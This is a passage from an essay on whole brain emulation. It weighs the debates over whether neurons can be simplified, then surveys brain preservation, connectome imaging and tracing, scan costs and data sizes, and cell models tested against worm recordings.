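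The weather comparison helps these readers, up to a point. A forecast for three weeks ahead will probably be wrong about the rain, but it will still describe plausible weather for the season. However, a model with a faulty rule, such as one that makes clouds hold too little water, will get the climate wrong. A faulty cell model could do similar damage. Drugs that weaken inhibitory synapses can cause seizures, so a model that made all of those synapses slightly too weak might not behave like any healthy person. An em may therefore tolerate slight errors in its starting state but not in its rules. How much error it could tolerate depends partly on how well large groups of neurons average out mistakes in their parts.

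Lee also accused Hanson of changing his position, from saying a brain could be ported without being understood to saying its key signals had to be identified. Hanson replied that he needed only decent models of each cell type, which is consistent with what he wrote in 1994. Still, Lee is right that finding the key signals is a separate research problem, and the word "port" makes it easy to overlook.

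Lee's other example was protein folding, which computers now predict better than he expected. He wrote that biologists knew what proteins are made of and understood the chemistry fairly well, yet even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. By 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold could predict many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had already worked out, rather than simulating the folding. This is encouraging for Hanson, since a usable shortcut existed where Lee doubted anyone would find one, but modellers of brain cells would probably need a comparable library of recordings to learn from.

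Lee suggested that brain simulation might be impractical in the same way as the hardest search problems, for which computing time can grow exponentially with their size. But an emulation calculates what each cell does next rather than searching for a solution, and doubling the number of cells roughly doubles the work if each cell has as many synapses as before. The total could still be far too large if modeling a single cell took a great deal of computation, so this objection also depends on how far one can simplify a neuron.

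### Is the molecule the basic unit?

The physicist Richard Jones thinks one can't simplify a neuron very far. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on his blog Soft Machines, he compares the brain with the processor in a mobile phone. Every such chip is different at the atomic scale, and no computer could simulate one atom by atom. Engineers can still predict a chip's outputs before it is made, because they designed its parts to have sharp thresholds and to work the same way despite small atomic differences. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect it to have a clean digital layer that one could copy on its own. The brain's activity also keeps altering its physical structure, as experience strengthens and weakens synapses.

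Jones concludes that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in living things. Ion channels, for instance, are proteins that open or close pores in a cell's membrane in response to voltage. Other proteins release or detect neurotransmitters, and some act like logic gates, because what they produce depends on which small molecules are attached to them. He argues that a true simulation would have to represent all this at the molecular scale, which is beyond any computer we can foresee.

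In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that evolution does produce modular designs. Bodies have separate organs, one main type of muscle that serves many purposes, and one blood system that carries nearly everything. He says Jones's reasoning would also imply that nobody could emulate the functions of bones, muscles and lungs without modelling every molecule in them. On machinery that changes as it works, Hanson points to FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture.

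Hanson is right that a model of a cell need not track every molecule the cell depends on. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 ion channels of some type, and each is open half the time at random. The number open at any moment will typically be within about 50 of 5,000, or 1 per cent. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of electrical signals in axons, rely on this regularity by tracking only the fraction of channels that are open. Averages work less well for small groups. With 20 molecules, the typical variation is about 22 per cent, so a model of a single synapse might have to include randomness. A random number generator can easily supply it, as Jones himself says. He also suggests, very tentatively, that the randomness might come from quantum effects that make uploading impossible in principle.

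The FPGA example is less convincing. An FPGA's designers decide in advance which connections can change and which commands will change them, whereas neuroscientists have to discover how synapses change. Jones also points out that the equations for a synapse need different parameter values for different synapses, and that these values change over time. Unless a scan reveals them, someone would have to measure every synapse separately. Hanson accepts that scans will need substantial chemical detail, so he and Jones disagree partly about how much is needed. They also have different goals. Jones requires an upload's outputs to be indistinguishable from the original's, but an em could fail that test and still be good at its job.

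### Is a rock a signal processor?

Caplan objects to the concept of a signal processor itself. In 2012 he accused Hanson of taking the metaphor that the mind is a computer literally. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he did mean it literally, because processing signals is the brain's main function. Caplan answered on Econlib that Hanson uses "signal processor" so broadly that even a rock qualifies, since it "processes" signals about the mass and distance of other objects by moving or staying still. He argued that if everything is a signal processor, nothing interesting follows from calling the brain one.

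In *Functions /= Tautologies*, Hanson compares brains to table legs. We can assess any object for how well it holds things up, but this doesn't make the theory of structural support empty. We can use the theory to identify objects that make good table legs, replace a missing leg, and predict what something will be like if we know that someone made it to be a table leg. This is a good answer to Caplan. Hanson's claim has content because he is claiming that selection shaped brains to process signals, and nothing shaped rocks to do so.

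But selection may not have produced a clean separation between signals and everything else. Stephen Diamond, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that evolution can only take small steps from existing designs, so it may never reach one whose signal processing is pure. Lee had similarly said that natural selection doesn't favour systems for being mathematically convenient. Engineers keep stray influences out of their circuits partly so that other engineers can understand the circuits, but selection removes an influence only if it does harm. If the level of some chemical showed how recently an animal had eaten, its neurons might evolve to rely on that chemical, and a modeller would then have to include it as another signal.

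In the notation above, the chemical would move from $r$ to $s$. Hanson's argument gives a good reason to think that brains ignore most of their physical detail, such as the positions of water molecules, but it doesn't limit how many kinds of variable belong in $s$. He admitted in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that nobody knows how many there are, and that emulation gets harder as the number rises.

### A simple rule may exist and still be hard to find

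Even if every type of cell follows a fairly simple rule, people might fail to discover it. The decoupling argument is a reason to think such rules exist, but it is much less help in finding them. Hanson acknowledged this in 1994, when he wrote that the nature of ordinary physics and the stability of brain states should ensure that a good enough model exists, "though it may be hard to find".

Hanson relies on the general pace of progress to show that people will find the rules. In the passage Byrnes quotes, he says that if progress continues as it has for the last few centuries, we will understand how brain cells process signals "within a millennium at the most". He made a much bolder prediction to Horgan when he suggested that the technology will probably be ready within roughly a century.

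Hanson also bets that cells will be easier to model than whole brains. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that cells seem to do something pretty simple in the parts of the brain that engineers have already emulated, such as those that handle the first stages of sight and hearing. He says he could be wrong if evolution missed a simple way to build intelligence and instead used cells too complex to simplify much. His examples are probably the easiest cases, since researchers can control what an eye sees or an ear hears and know roughly what the first cells to process it are for.

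Evidence about other neurons is mixed. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* discusses a simple model in which each neuron adds up weighted "votes" from its inputs. The model approximates many neurons well but can fail badly for some. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) says that all neurons share the same basic mechanism, but practically every other feature varies between types and even between individual cells. If the differences between individual cells matter, an emulation will need settings for each cell from the scan, as well as a rule for each type.

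### Knowing what to measure

Byrnes agrees that the first step towards uploading is to map a human connectome, but he doubts that researchers could then complete the upload by measuring how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs. He would rather work out what the brain's circuits are for, because without knowing this, researchers can't tell whether they have measured the right things.

One of his examples is taste aversion. An animal that eats an unfamiliar food and feels ill a few hours later learns to avoid that food. In one region of the cortex, a new taste sets off two molecular changes after 15 to 30 minutes. One fades after three hours and the other after eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds would be unable to explain why the same cell responded differently to the same input.

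In another example, a group of neurons releases the hormone oxytocin during breastfeeding in synchronised bursts every few minutes, although no synapses or electrical junctions link the cells. Researchers took decades to explain this, even though they knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to reproduce and the cells were unusually easy to study. In a model from 2008, the neurons coordinate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals. Someone with only a list of cells and synapses would have had no reason to look for these chemical signals.

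Hanson could rightly reply that a complete description of each type of cell would include everything in these examples, whether or not anyone knew what it was for. But no laboratory can test a cell's response to everything. Testing one type of worm neuron with 300 of the worm's neuropeptides, one at a time, would take 300 experiments, and testing every pair would take 44,850. Varying the dose or waiting eight hours for an effect would add to the work. There is also no official list of the brain components an emulation must include, as Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* points out. Researchers therefore have to choose what to test, which is easier when they know what a circuit does.

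Byrnes also questions whether there are fewer things to learn about cells than about circuits. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which have to specify the whole body, so he thinks the brain can't have more than a few thousand distinct functional parts. There might be about as many kinds of low-level components. This is a rough guess, since the same genes can help build many circuits, but it weakens the idea that modelling cells is an obvious shortcut.

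A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested avoiding both kinds of research. Engineers could record a mouse's behaviour in great detail and train an artificial neural network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. The result would be a simulation rather than an emulation. Like the language model trained on a diary, it would lack any memory that never affected the recorded behaviour. The commenter proposed training a second network to predict the first one's settings from brain scans, which might recover some of what was missing.

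Byrnes asks for much less than a full theory of the mind. Modellers would not need to know which synapses store a woman's memory of her sixth birthday if they copied all her synapses accurately. But they would need to understand her brain's circuits well enough to judge what they could safely leave out. For example, if they knew that a mechanism served only to release milk, they could omit it from an em that would never nurse a child. Otherwise, they would have to measure and copy it in case it mattered.

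## How is a brain turned into a wiring diagram?

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Cell*, September 2026) presents the largest finished connectome, that of a male fruit fly. The researchers preserved, stained, cut up and photographed the fly's brain and nerve cord, then traced each cell through the photographs. A human brain would go through much the same steps, but it has about 15 million times the volume, and every step can destroy information that an emulation might need.

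### Preserving the tissue

A brain starts to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply. Technicians stop this with a fixative, usually an aldehyde such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, which links proteins together and holds the cells in shape. A fly's brain is small enough to soak in fixative. In a human brain, the fixative would take too long to seep into the middle, so technicians would have to pump it through the blood vessels, and the tissue around any clotted vessel would keep decaying.

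Fixation ends all electrical activity and fails to preserve many of the small molecules dissolved in the cells. An emulation probably doesn't need a record of the electrical activity, since people keep their memories through deep anaesthesia. It is harder to say whether the lost molecules matter, because nobody knows which ones a model must include.

Fixed tissue still changes slowly in storage, but aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation can keep it much longer. Technicians fix the brain, gradually replace its water with antifreeze, and then cool it until it sets like glass. The antifreeze prevents ice crystals from tearing the membranes, and the fixative stops the antifreeze from drawing water out of the cells and shrivelling the brain. The fixative also makes it practically impossible to revive the tissue, so anyone who chooses this method is relying on a future scan.

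The Brain Preservation Foundation offered two prizes for preserving a whole mammal brain well enough for electron microscopes to trace its connections. (Kenneth Hayworth, the foundation's president, also co-authored the male fly map.) The Californian company 21st Century Medicine won both with this technique, in 2016 with a rabbit's brain and in 2018 with a pig's. The judges inspected samples from different regions. Their findings are good evidence that the technique protects synapses, though tracing a connectome from a brain preserved this way would be stronger evidence.

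Preserving a dying patient's brain is harder than preserving a laboratory animal's, because doctors can't start until the patient is legally dead. In March 2026, news outlets reported that Nectome, a company co-founded by one of the prizewinners, had preserved pig brains after death. According to Shafaq News' *تجربة طبية تنجح بحفظ بنية الدماغ*, Nectome's researchers began washing out a pig's blood vessels ten minutes after it died, then fixed the brain, added antifreeze and cooled it to −32 °C. After 14 minutes, the tissue would already have begun to decay. Infobae's *Un procedimiento experimental logra conservar la estructura cerebral* (2026) says the researchers could still identify cells and synapses in the preserved brains.

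Nectome wants to offer the procedure to terminally ill people in Oregon, where doctors may legally help them to die. Sceptics quoted by Live Science (2026) compare it to high-quality embalming. That may be fair, but an emulation needs only a brain that can be read, not one that can be revived. Stronger reasons for caution are that the reports all rely on the company's own announcement, and that a procedure that fails after a few minutes' delay would be useless to most people, because their deaths aren't planned.

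### Cutting and photographing

Unstained brain tissue looks almost uniform in an electron microscope, so technicians soak it in osmium or other heavy metals, which stick to membranes and make each cell's outline visible. The metals mark all cells alike, so the images are in shades of grey and leave out most of the brain's chemistry.

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To follow the wiring, a scan needs voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 to 20 nanometres across.

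The fly's nervous system was small enough to scan at 8 nanometres. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026), from Britain's research funding agency, says the team first cut it into 66 pieces. According to Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the preprint of the *Cell* paper, an electron microscope photographed the surface of a piece, an ion beam burned away a very thin layer, and the microscope photographed the surface underneath. Seven microscopes did this for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels. The ion beam leaves no sections to lose or put in the wrong order, but it destroys each layer, so nobody can retake a bad picture.

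Other laboratories use a diamond knife to cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Some methods keep the sections so that researchers can photograph them again. But a section can tear or fold, and losing one leaves a gap in every neuron that passed through it. Technicians must first divide larger brains into slabs about a millimetre thick, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that clean cuts become increasingly difficult as brains get bigger.

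Expansion microscopy uses light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, so technicians embed the tissue in a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart in all directions until the synapses are visible under the microscope. A human brain expanded twentyfold in each direction would fill about 9,600 litres.

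The main advantage of expansion is that technicians can attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins. In a 2025 method called LICONN, researchers traced neurons in mouse tissue and labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. They also labelled gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopy usually misses. They then trained software to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone. If such predictions work elsewhere in the brain, a large scan could use fewer labels. The main risk is distortion, since tissue that swells unevenly is harder to piece together. Nobody has tried expansion on anything close to the scale of a human brain.

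X-rays pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so the tissue needs fewer cuts. They also leave the sample in one piece for other kinds of microscope, although high doses damage it. The best resolution is around 30 to 40 nanometres, and researchers have seen individual synapses only under special laboratory conditions. The microscopes usually depend on synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators with long waiting lists. One consortium intends to X-ray a whole human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to follow thin axons.

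| Method | Resolution | Time for one machine to image 1 mm³ | Molecular information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with ion beam (male fly) | 8 nm voxels | About 92 years | Very little |
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 10 nm voxels | About 2 months | Very little |
| Expansion (LICONN) | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | About 9 months | Chosen proteins |
| X-ray | 30–40 nm at best | Not yet established at this resolution | Little so far |

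The times are calculated from the volumes and speeds in Berg and colleagues and in Zanichelli and colleagues. LICONN does well for a method that used a standard microscope, since the 91-beam machine is one of the most expensive in the field. Electron microscopy has produced nearly all the existing maps at this level of detail, but a modeller would learn much more from an expanded brain.

### Tracing the neurons

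By 1971, the Cambridge laboratory that mapped the worm had bought a large computer for the job. Gerry Rubin, then a student there and later a senior author of the male fly map, recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his colleagues took about two years to realise it was nowhere near powerful enough. They went back to tracing by hand.

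Software now does most of the tracing. It first aligns the images, and mistakes at this stage cause many of the later ones. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best methods misalign as few as 0.06 per cent of image pairs. But a millimetre of axon can pass through 50,000 images, so even this rate leaves about 30 misalignments per millimetre.

The gaps between separately cut blocks are another problem. Michał Januszewski of Google Research says in the same news report that his team uses generative AI to make the tissue look continuous. This helps the software follow an axon from one block to the next. However, the filled-in tissue is a guess and can't restore a synapse that the cut destroyed.

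The software then works out which voxels belong to which cell. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes Google's flood-filling networks, which start from a single pixel and keep adding others that appear to belong to the same object. The networks sometimes split a neuron into fragments or merge two neurons into one. Mergers can be especially harmful because a model built from the map would assign both neurons' synapses to a single cell.

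People have to find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human work on the male fly at 44 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour for each of the 166,700 neurons. Asimov Press gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more because it is larger and has many more branches. If human neurons also took 40 hours each, proofreading all 86 billion would take 1.7 billion working years.

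Google's newer system, PATHFINDER, assembles fragments into many possible neurons and uses a second network to judge which ones have realistic shapes. Its developers reported in a 2025 preprint that it made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. Januszewski and Jain say they have since improved its speed and accuracy by including synthetic neurons in its training. An 84-fold gain would still leave about 20 million working years of proofreading for a human brain, which would take a staff of 20,000 a thousand years.

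PATHFINDER evaluates a possible neuron by how closely it resembles neurons that people have already checked, so it might reject a real one with an unusual shape. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to copy a particular person. Researchers could test for such errors by checking a random sample by hand.

### Giving each neuron a barcode

Tracing would be much easier if every neuron had its own colour. In 2007, researchers used a method called Brainbow to make mouse neurons produce different mixtures of fluorescent proteins, which gave roughly 100 distinguishable colours. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, is developing a version with many more combinations. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random selection of them. After the animal's death, technicians expand the tissue and stain it in several rounds to reveal each neuron's selection, which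 is called its barcode. Software can then match two pieces of an axon even if the section between them is missing.

With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, there are $2^{25}$ barcodes, or about 34 million. This means that each barcode would belong to about 2,600 neurons in a human brain. Most of these would be far apart and easy to distinguish by position. The confusing cases are neurons that share a barcode and also connect to each other. If a neuron connects to 5,000 others, the chance that at least one has the same barcode is about

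$$\frac{5{,}000}{2^{25}} \approx 0.015\%$$

That would affect around 13 million neurons, close to the 10 million that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate. They think this compares well with the error rate of electron microscopy.

Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. A virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A neuron's distant branches may also contain a different mixture of proteins from its cell body. Neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, and people whose brains are already in storage could not benefit. For them, research on software like PATHFINDER is more useful.

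### The maps so far

| Map | Year | Neurons | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, *C. elegans* | 1986 | About 300 | Complete, combined from several worms |
| Half of a female fly's brain | 2020 | 25,000 | Proofread |
| Female fly's brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | 139,255 | Complete |
| Male fly's brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | Complete |
| 1 mm³ of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 120,000 | About 1,700 fully proofread |
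| 1 mm³ of human temporal cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | About 100 fully proofread |

The male fly's map is the first to show a fly's brain connected to its nerve cord through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Januszewski and Jain also mention a recent complete map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. Since the first worm map, researchers have made about nine more maps of individual worms.

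A "complete" connectome is still missing many synapses. In the preprint, Berg and colleagues say their software detected 312 million contacts at which a neuron receives a signal. Roughly 18 per cent of its detections were false, and it missed about 19 per cent of the real contacts. Only 40.1 per cent of the detected contacts, or 125 million, had a proofread neuron on both sides. This matches Januszewski and Jain's count of synaptic connections, though UKRI gives 124 million. Most of the other detected contacts involve a receiving twig that nobody has attached to a neuron.

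These gaps affect weak connections more than strong ones, because neurons that influence each other strongly tend to share many synapses. If each synapse had an independent 40 per cent chance of appearing in the map, a connection with ten synapses would be missed only 0.6 per cent of the time ($0.6^{10}$), while a connection with one would be missed 60 per cent of the time. Real losses are probably more clustered than this, because when a twig is missing from the map, all its synapses are missing too.

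The tracing seems reliable. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 per cent of the male fly's neurons to cell types in earlier fly maps, and had to revise the classification of only about 4 per cent of the neurons in the FlyWire map, which came from a different fly. Serious tracing errors would have made such close agreement unlikely, though the check is not fully independent because some of the same researchers worked on both maps.

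Mammals are far behind. Mapping the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex produced 523 million automatically detected synapses, but proofreaders have finished less than 2 per cent of its neurons. The human sample is a still smaller part of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the brain as 0.00007 per cent in one place and 0.000001 per cent in another. A brain of 1.2 litres contains 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the right figure is

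$$\frac{1}{1{,}200{,}000} \approx 0.00008\%$$

Their first percentage is about right for a slightly larger brain. The second is about 80 times too small, probably because someone put a percentage sign after the fraction (close to 0.000001) without multiplying it by 100.

The next complete map may be of a young zebrafish, whose brain is small enough for current methods and transparent enough for researchers to record its activity before mapping it. Google and its collaborators have released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and structure from the same fish, and they are preparing a map that includes the neurons' molecular types. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the team behind the male fly map wants to map young zebrafish and adult *Danionella*, another small fish. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain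 by 2028.

### How much data would a human scan produce?

A volume of 1.2 litres is $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ cubic nanometres. With voxels measuring 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which would suit thin sections, the number of voxels is

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{24}}{5 \times 5 \times 50} \approx 10^{21}$$

At one byte per voxel, this comes to about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, mostly because they allow two bytes per voxel. Their voxels, 10-nanometre cubes, are only slightly smaller in volume. They cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for the world's total storage capacity in 2025, so the uncompressed data for one brain would fill about a seventh of it.

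Existing methods can compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues say the largest data centres can hold several exabytes, so storing a compressed scan would be expensive but feasible.

The wiring diagram would be much smaller than the images. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so recording which two neurons a synapse joins takes about 9 bytes. A list of $10^{14}$ synapses would take up roughly a petabyte (a thousand terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues advise keeping enough of the images, even after the list is complete, to show the internal structures of cells, in case an emulation needs those details.

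### What would a human map cost?

Mapping the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would cost about $8.6 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the US economy produces in a year. To map a human brain for $100 billion, researchers would need to cut the cost to a little over $1 per neuron.

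*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' findings, includes a chart in which the cost per neuron falls towards $1 by about 2030. That would be a much faster fall than in the past. The cost fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in about 2024, halving roughly every five years, and at that rate it would not reach $1 until the late 2050s. The $100 figure comes from small animals with simple neurons. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, according to Asimov Press.

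The argument that costs will fall faster depends on automating the proofreading. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion. If software did nearly all the proofreading, the total would fall by more than 95 per cent. Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, assumes this much automation in his Asimov Press essay and estimates that a first mouse connectome would then cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and a first human one about $100 billion.

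Schons reaches the human figure by multiplying the mouse figure by 1,000, which may be too optimistic because imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. At the Wellcome Trust's prices, imaging a human brain would cost $480–720 billion even if proofreading were free. A budget of $100 billion would therefore require imaging to become at least five to seven times cheaper, which might be possible if expansion let laboratories use fast light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel.

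## How does a wiring diagram become a working model?

Even a finished human connectome would not run on a computer as it stands, because electron microscope images contain few of the numbers a program needs for each synapse and cell.

### What the wiring leaves out

A synapse can excite the receiving cell or inhibit it. Modellers usually infer this sign from the neurotransmitter, and *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites* (Wang, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) lists which transmitters the worm's neurons use. But the inference can be wrong. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals. In the worm, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide.

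The strength of a connection is uncertain too. Two neurons joined by ten synapses probably influence each other more than two joined by one, but the effect of each synapse depends on how much transmitter it releases and how many receptors the receiving cell has there. Cells also differ in excitability. One with more of a certain ion channel may fire in response to an input that does not make its neighbour fire.

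The worm's wiring diagram includes gap junctions, but most larger diagrams do not. Neuromodulators can strengthen some connections and weaken others within seconds, so a connectome shows the routes a signal might take but not which are open at the moment. Finally, a static map contains no learning rules, which specify how activity changes the strength of a synapse. A model with fixed synapses might recall old memories, but it could not store new ones in its synapses.

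### A simple cell model

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest cell models that produces spikes. It treats a neuron as a single container of charge that fills when inputs arrive and slowly leaks:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the voltage it returns to without input. $I(t)$ is the incoming current at time $t$, and $R$ is the membrane's resistance, which determines how far a given current moves the voltage. The time constant $\tau$ sets the speed of the leak. When $V$ reaches a threshold, $V_{\text{th}}$, the model records a spike and resets $V$, here to $V_{\text{rest}}$.

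To connect the cells, a modeller can make each incoming spike move the receiving cell's voltage by a step

$$w = s\,n\,J$$

where $n$ is the number of synapses in the connectome, $J$ is the strength of one synapse, and $s$ is +1 for an excitatory connection and −1 for an inhibitory one.

Suppose neuron A excites neuron B. B's threshold is 10 millivolts above rest, its time constant $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds, each synapse contributes 0.5 millivolts per spike, and A fires every 10 milliseconds. Between A's spikes, B loses about 39 per cent of its voltage above rest, because $e^{-10/20} \approx 0.61$. If ten synapses connect A to B, each spike adds 5 millivolts, so B's voltage above rest reaches 5.0, 8.0, 9.9 and then 11.0 millivolts. B therefore crosses its threshold on A's fourth spike, fires, and returns to rest.

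| Synapses from A to B | Step per spike | When B fires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 mV | Never (the voltage levels off at 6.4 mV) |
| 10 | 5 mV | On every fourth spike from A |
| 15 | 7.5 mV | On every second spike from A |
| 20 | 10 mV | On every spike from A |

Increasing the synapses from five to ten makes B fire, so an error in the count can greatly change the result. Timing also matters. If A fired every 20 milliseconds, ten synapses would never be enough to make B fire, because B would lose too much charge between spikes.

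Only about 40 per cent of the contacts detected in the male fly's map have a proofread neuron on both sides. If every connection lost the same share of its contacts, a modeller could compensate by multiplying $J$ by 2.5. Uneven losses are harder to correct because they change the relative strengths of the connections.

### Dividing a cell into compartments

The integrate-and-fire model gives the whole cell one voltage, so a synapse's position on the cell has no effect. In a real neuron, a signal from the tip of a long dendrite weakens on its way to the cell body. An inhibitory synapse partway along a branch can block excitation from further out while barely affecting the other branches.

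Compartmental models capture these effects by dividing the cell into short pieces, each with its own voltage. For piece $k$,

$$C_k \frac{dV_k}{dt} = I_k - I_{\text{ion},k} + \sum_j g_{kj}(V_j - V_k)$$

$C_k$ is the piece's capacity to store charge, $I_k$ is the current from its synapses, and $I_{\text{ion},k}$ is the current that leaves through its ion channels. The sum covers the neighbouring pieces $j$, and $g_{kj}$ measures how easily current flows between pieces $k$ and $j$.

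A modeller can estimate the $g_{kj}$ terms from the cell's shape in the scan, but the scan does not show the ion channels. A cell with 100 compartments and eight kinds of channel could need 800 channel densities, whereas an integrate-and-fire cell needs about five numbers. A more realistic model therefore has more values that the modeller could get wrong. Whether an emulation needs compartments at all is a separate question.

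### Many settings can produce the same activity

Modellers can fit the missing numbers to recordings of a living brain, but the right activity does not guarantee the right settings.

Suppose the scan shows five synapses from A to B. In one version of the model, each synapse contributes 1 millivolt and B's threshold is 10 millivolts above rest. In another, each contributes 0.5 millivolts and the threshold is 5 millivolts above rest. B fires on every fourth spike from A in both versions, so even a long recording of their spikes would not distinguish them. An experimenter could tell them apart by injecting a steady current that raises B's voltage by 7 millivolts, because only the cell with the lower threshold would fire.

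Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, found the same problem in a more realistic circuit. They simulated the pyloric network, a small group of neurons that produces a steady rhythm in the digestive system of crabs and lobsters. They ran more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model with different synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

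The paper suggested that real animals might differ just as widely. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations could support that conclusion. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, experimental recordings have since confirmed that animals with different underlying circuits share the same pyloric rhythm. But even if every real animal has the same settings, emulation is still difficult, because a modeller can choose the wrong settings if millions of combinations fit the recordings.

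Wrong settings may not show until conditions change. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes how pyloric circuits with the same normal rhythm "crash" in different ways at extreme temperatures. An em built with the wrong settings might similarly pass every test in ordinary conditions and then behave unlike the original under stress.

Software can at least show how large the problem is. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* presents a method that looks for the whole range of settings consistent with the data, instead of a single best fit, and applies it to 31 parameters of the crab circuit. An experimenter who knows the range can look for a measurement that would narrow it, as the injected current did for neuron B.

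### Testing the worm's wiring

Randi and colleagues ran the worm experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. It is the most thorough test so far of how well wiring predicts one neuron's effect on another. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to a purple light and glowed when active. They held each worm still for up to 40 minutes, switched on one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded the others in its head. Combining results from 113 worms, they covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and about two-thirds of all possible pairs.

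Only 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. Directly wired pairs were more likely to pass than unconnected ones, so the wiring helped predict which pairs would respond. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs passed a separate test for having no response.

The researchers also built a model from the connectome, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene expression to set its sign, and stimulated its neurons in the same way. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, the model's $R^2$ was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. When the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every existing connection to fit the measurements, the agreement improved but remained poor.

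A neuron called RID sent some of the signals that travelled outside the synapses. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. Those responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. A search for other cases found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in ordinary worms but not in the mutants.

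Those 53 pairs are only about 4 per cent of the responding pairs, although Randi and colleagues consider this a minimum. The wiring also predicted the mutants' responses poorly, so neuropeptides can't fully explain the mismatch. The model's assumptions about timing and cell properties may explain some of it. If so, the worm's wiring may be more useful than this test suggests, once there are better values for these. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) provides one missing piece, a map of which neurons could signal to each other through neuropeptides.

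The result may not apply to other animals. The engineered worms moved at roughly a seventh of the normal speed, so their nervous systems may not have been entirely normal. Neuropeptides also have to drift from cell to cell, which is easier in a tiny animal, and they may matter less for fast signalling in a large brain.

The atlas predicted the activity of undisturbed worms better than the connectome did. Researchers have also used it to test other models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, describes a simulation in which researchers stimulated neurons one at a time to produce a map comparable to the real one.

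### Testing the fly's wiring

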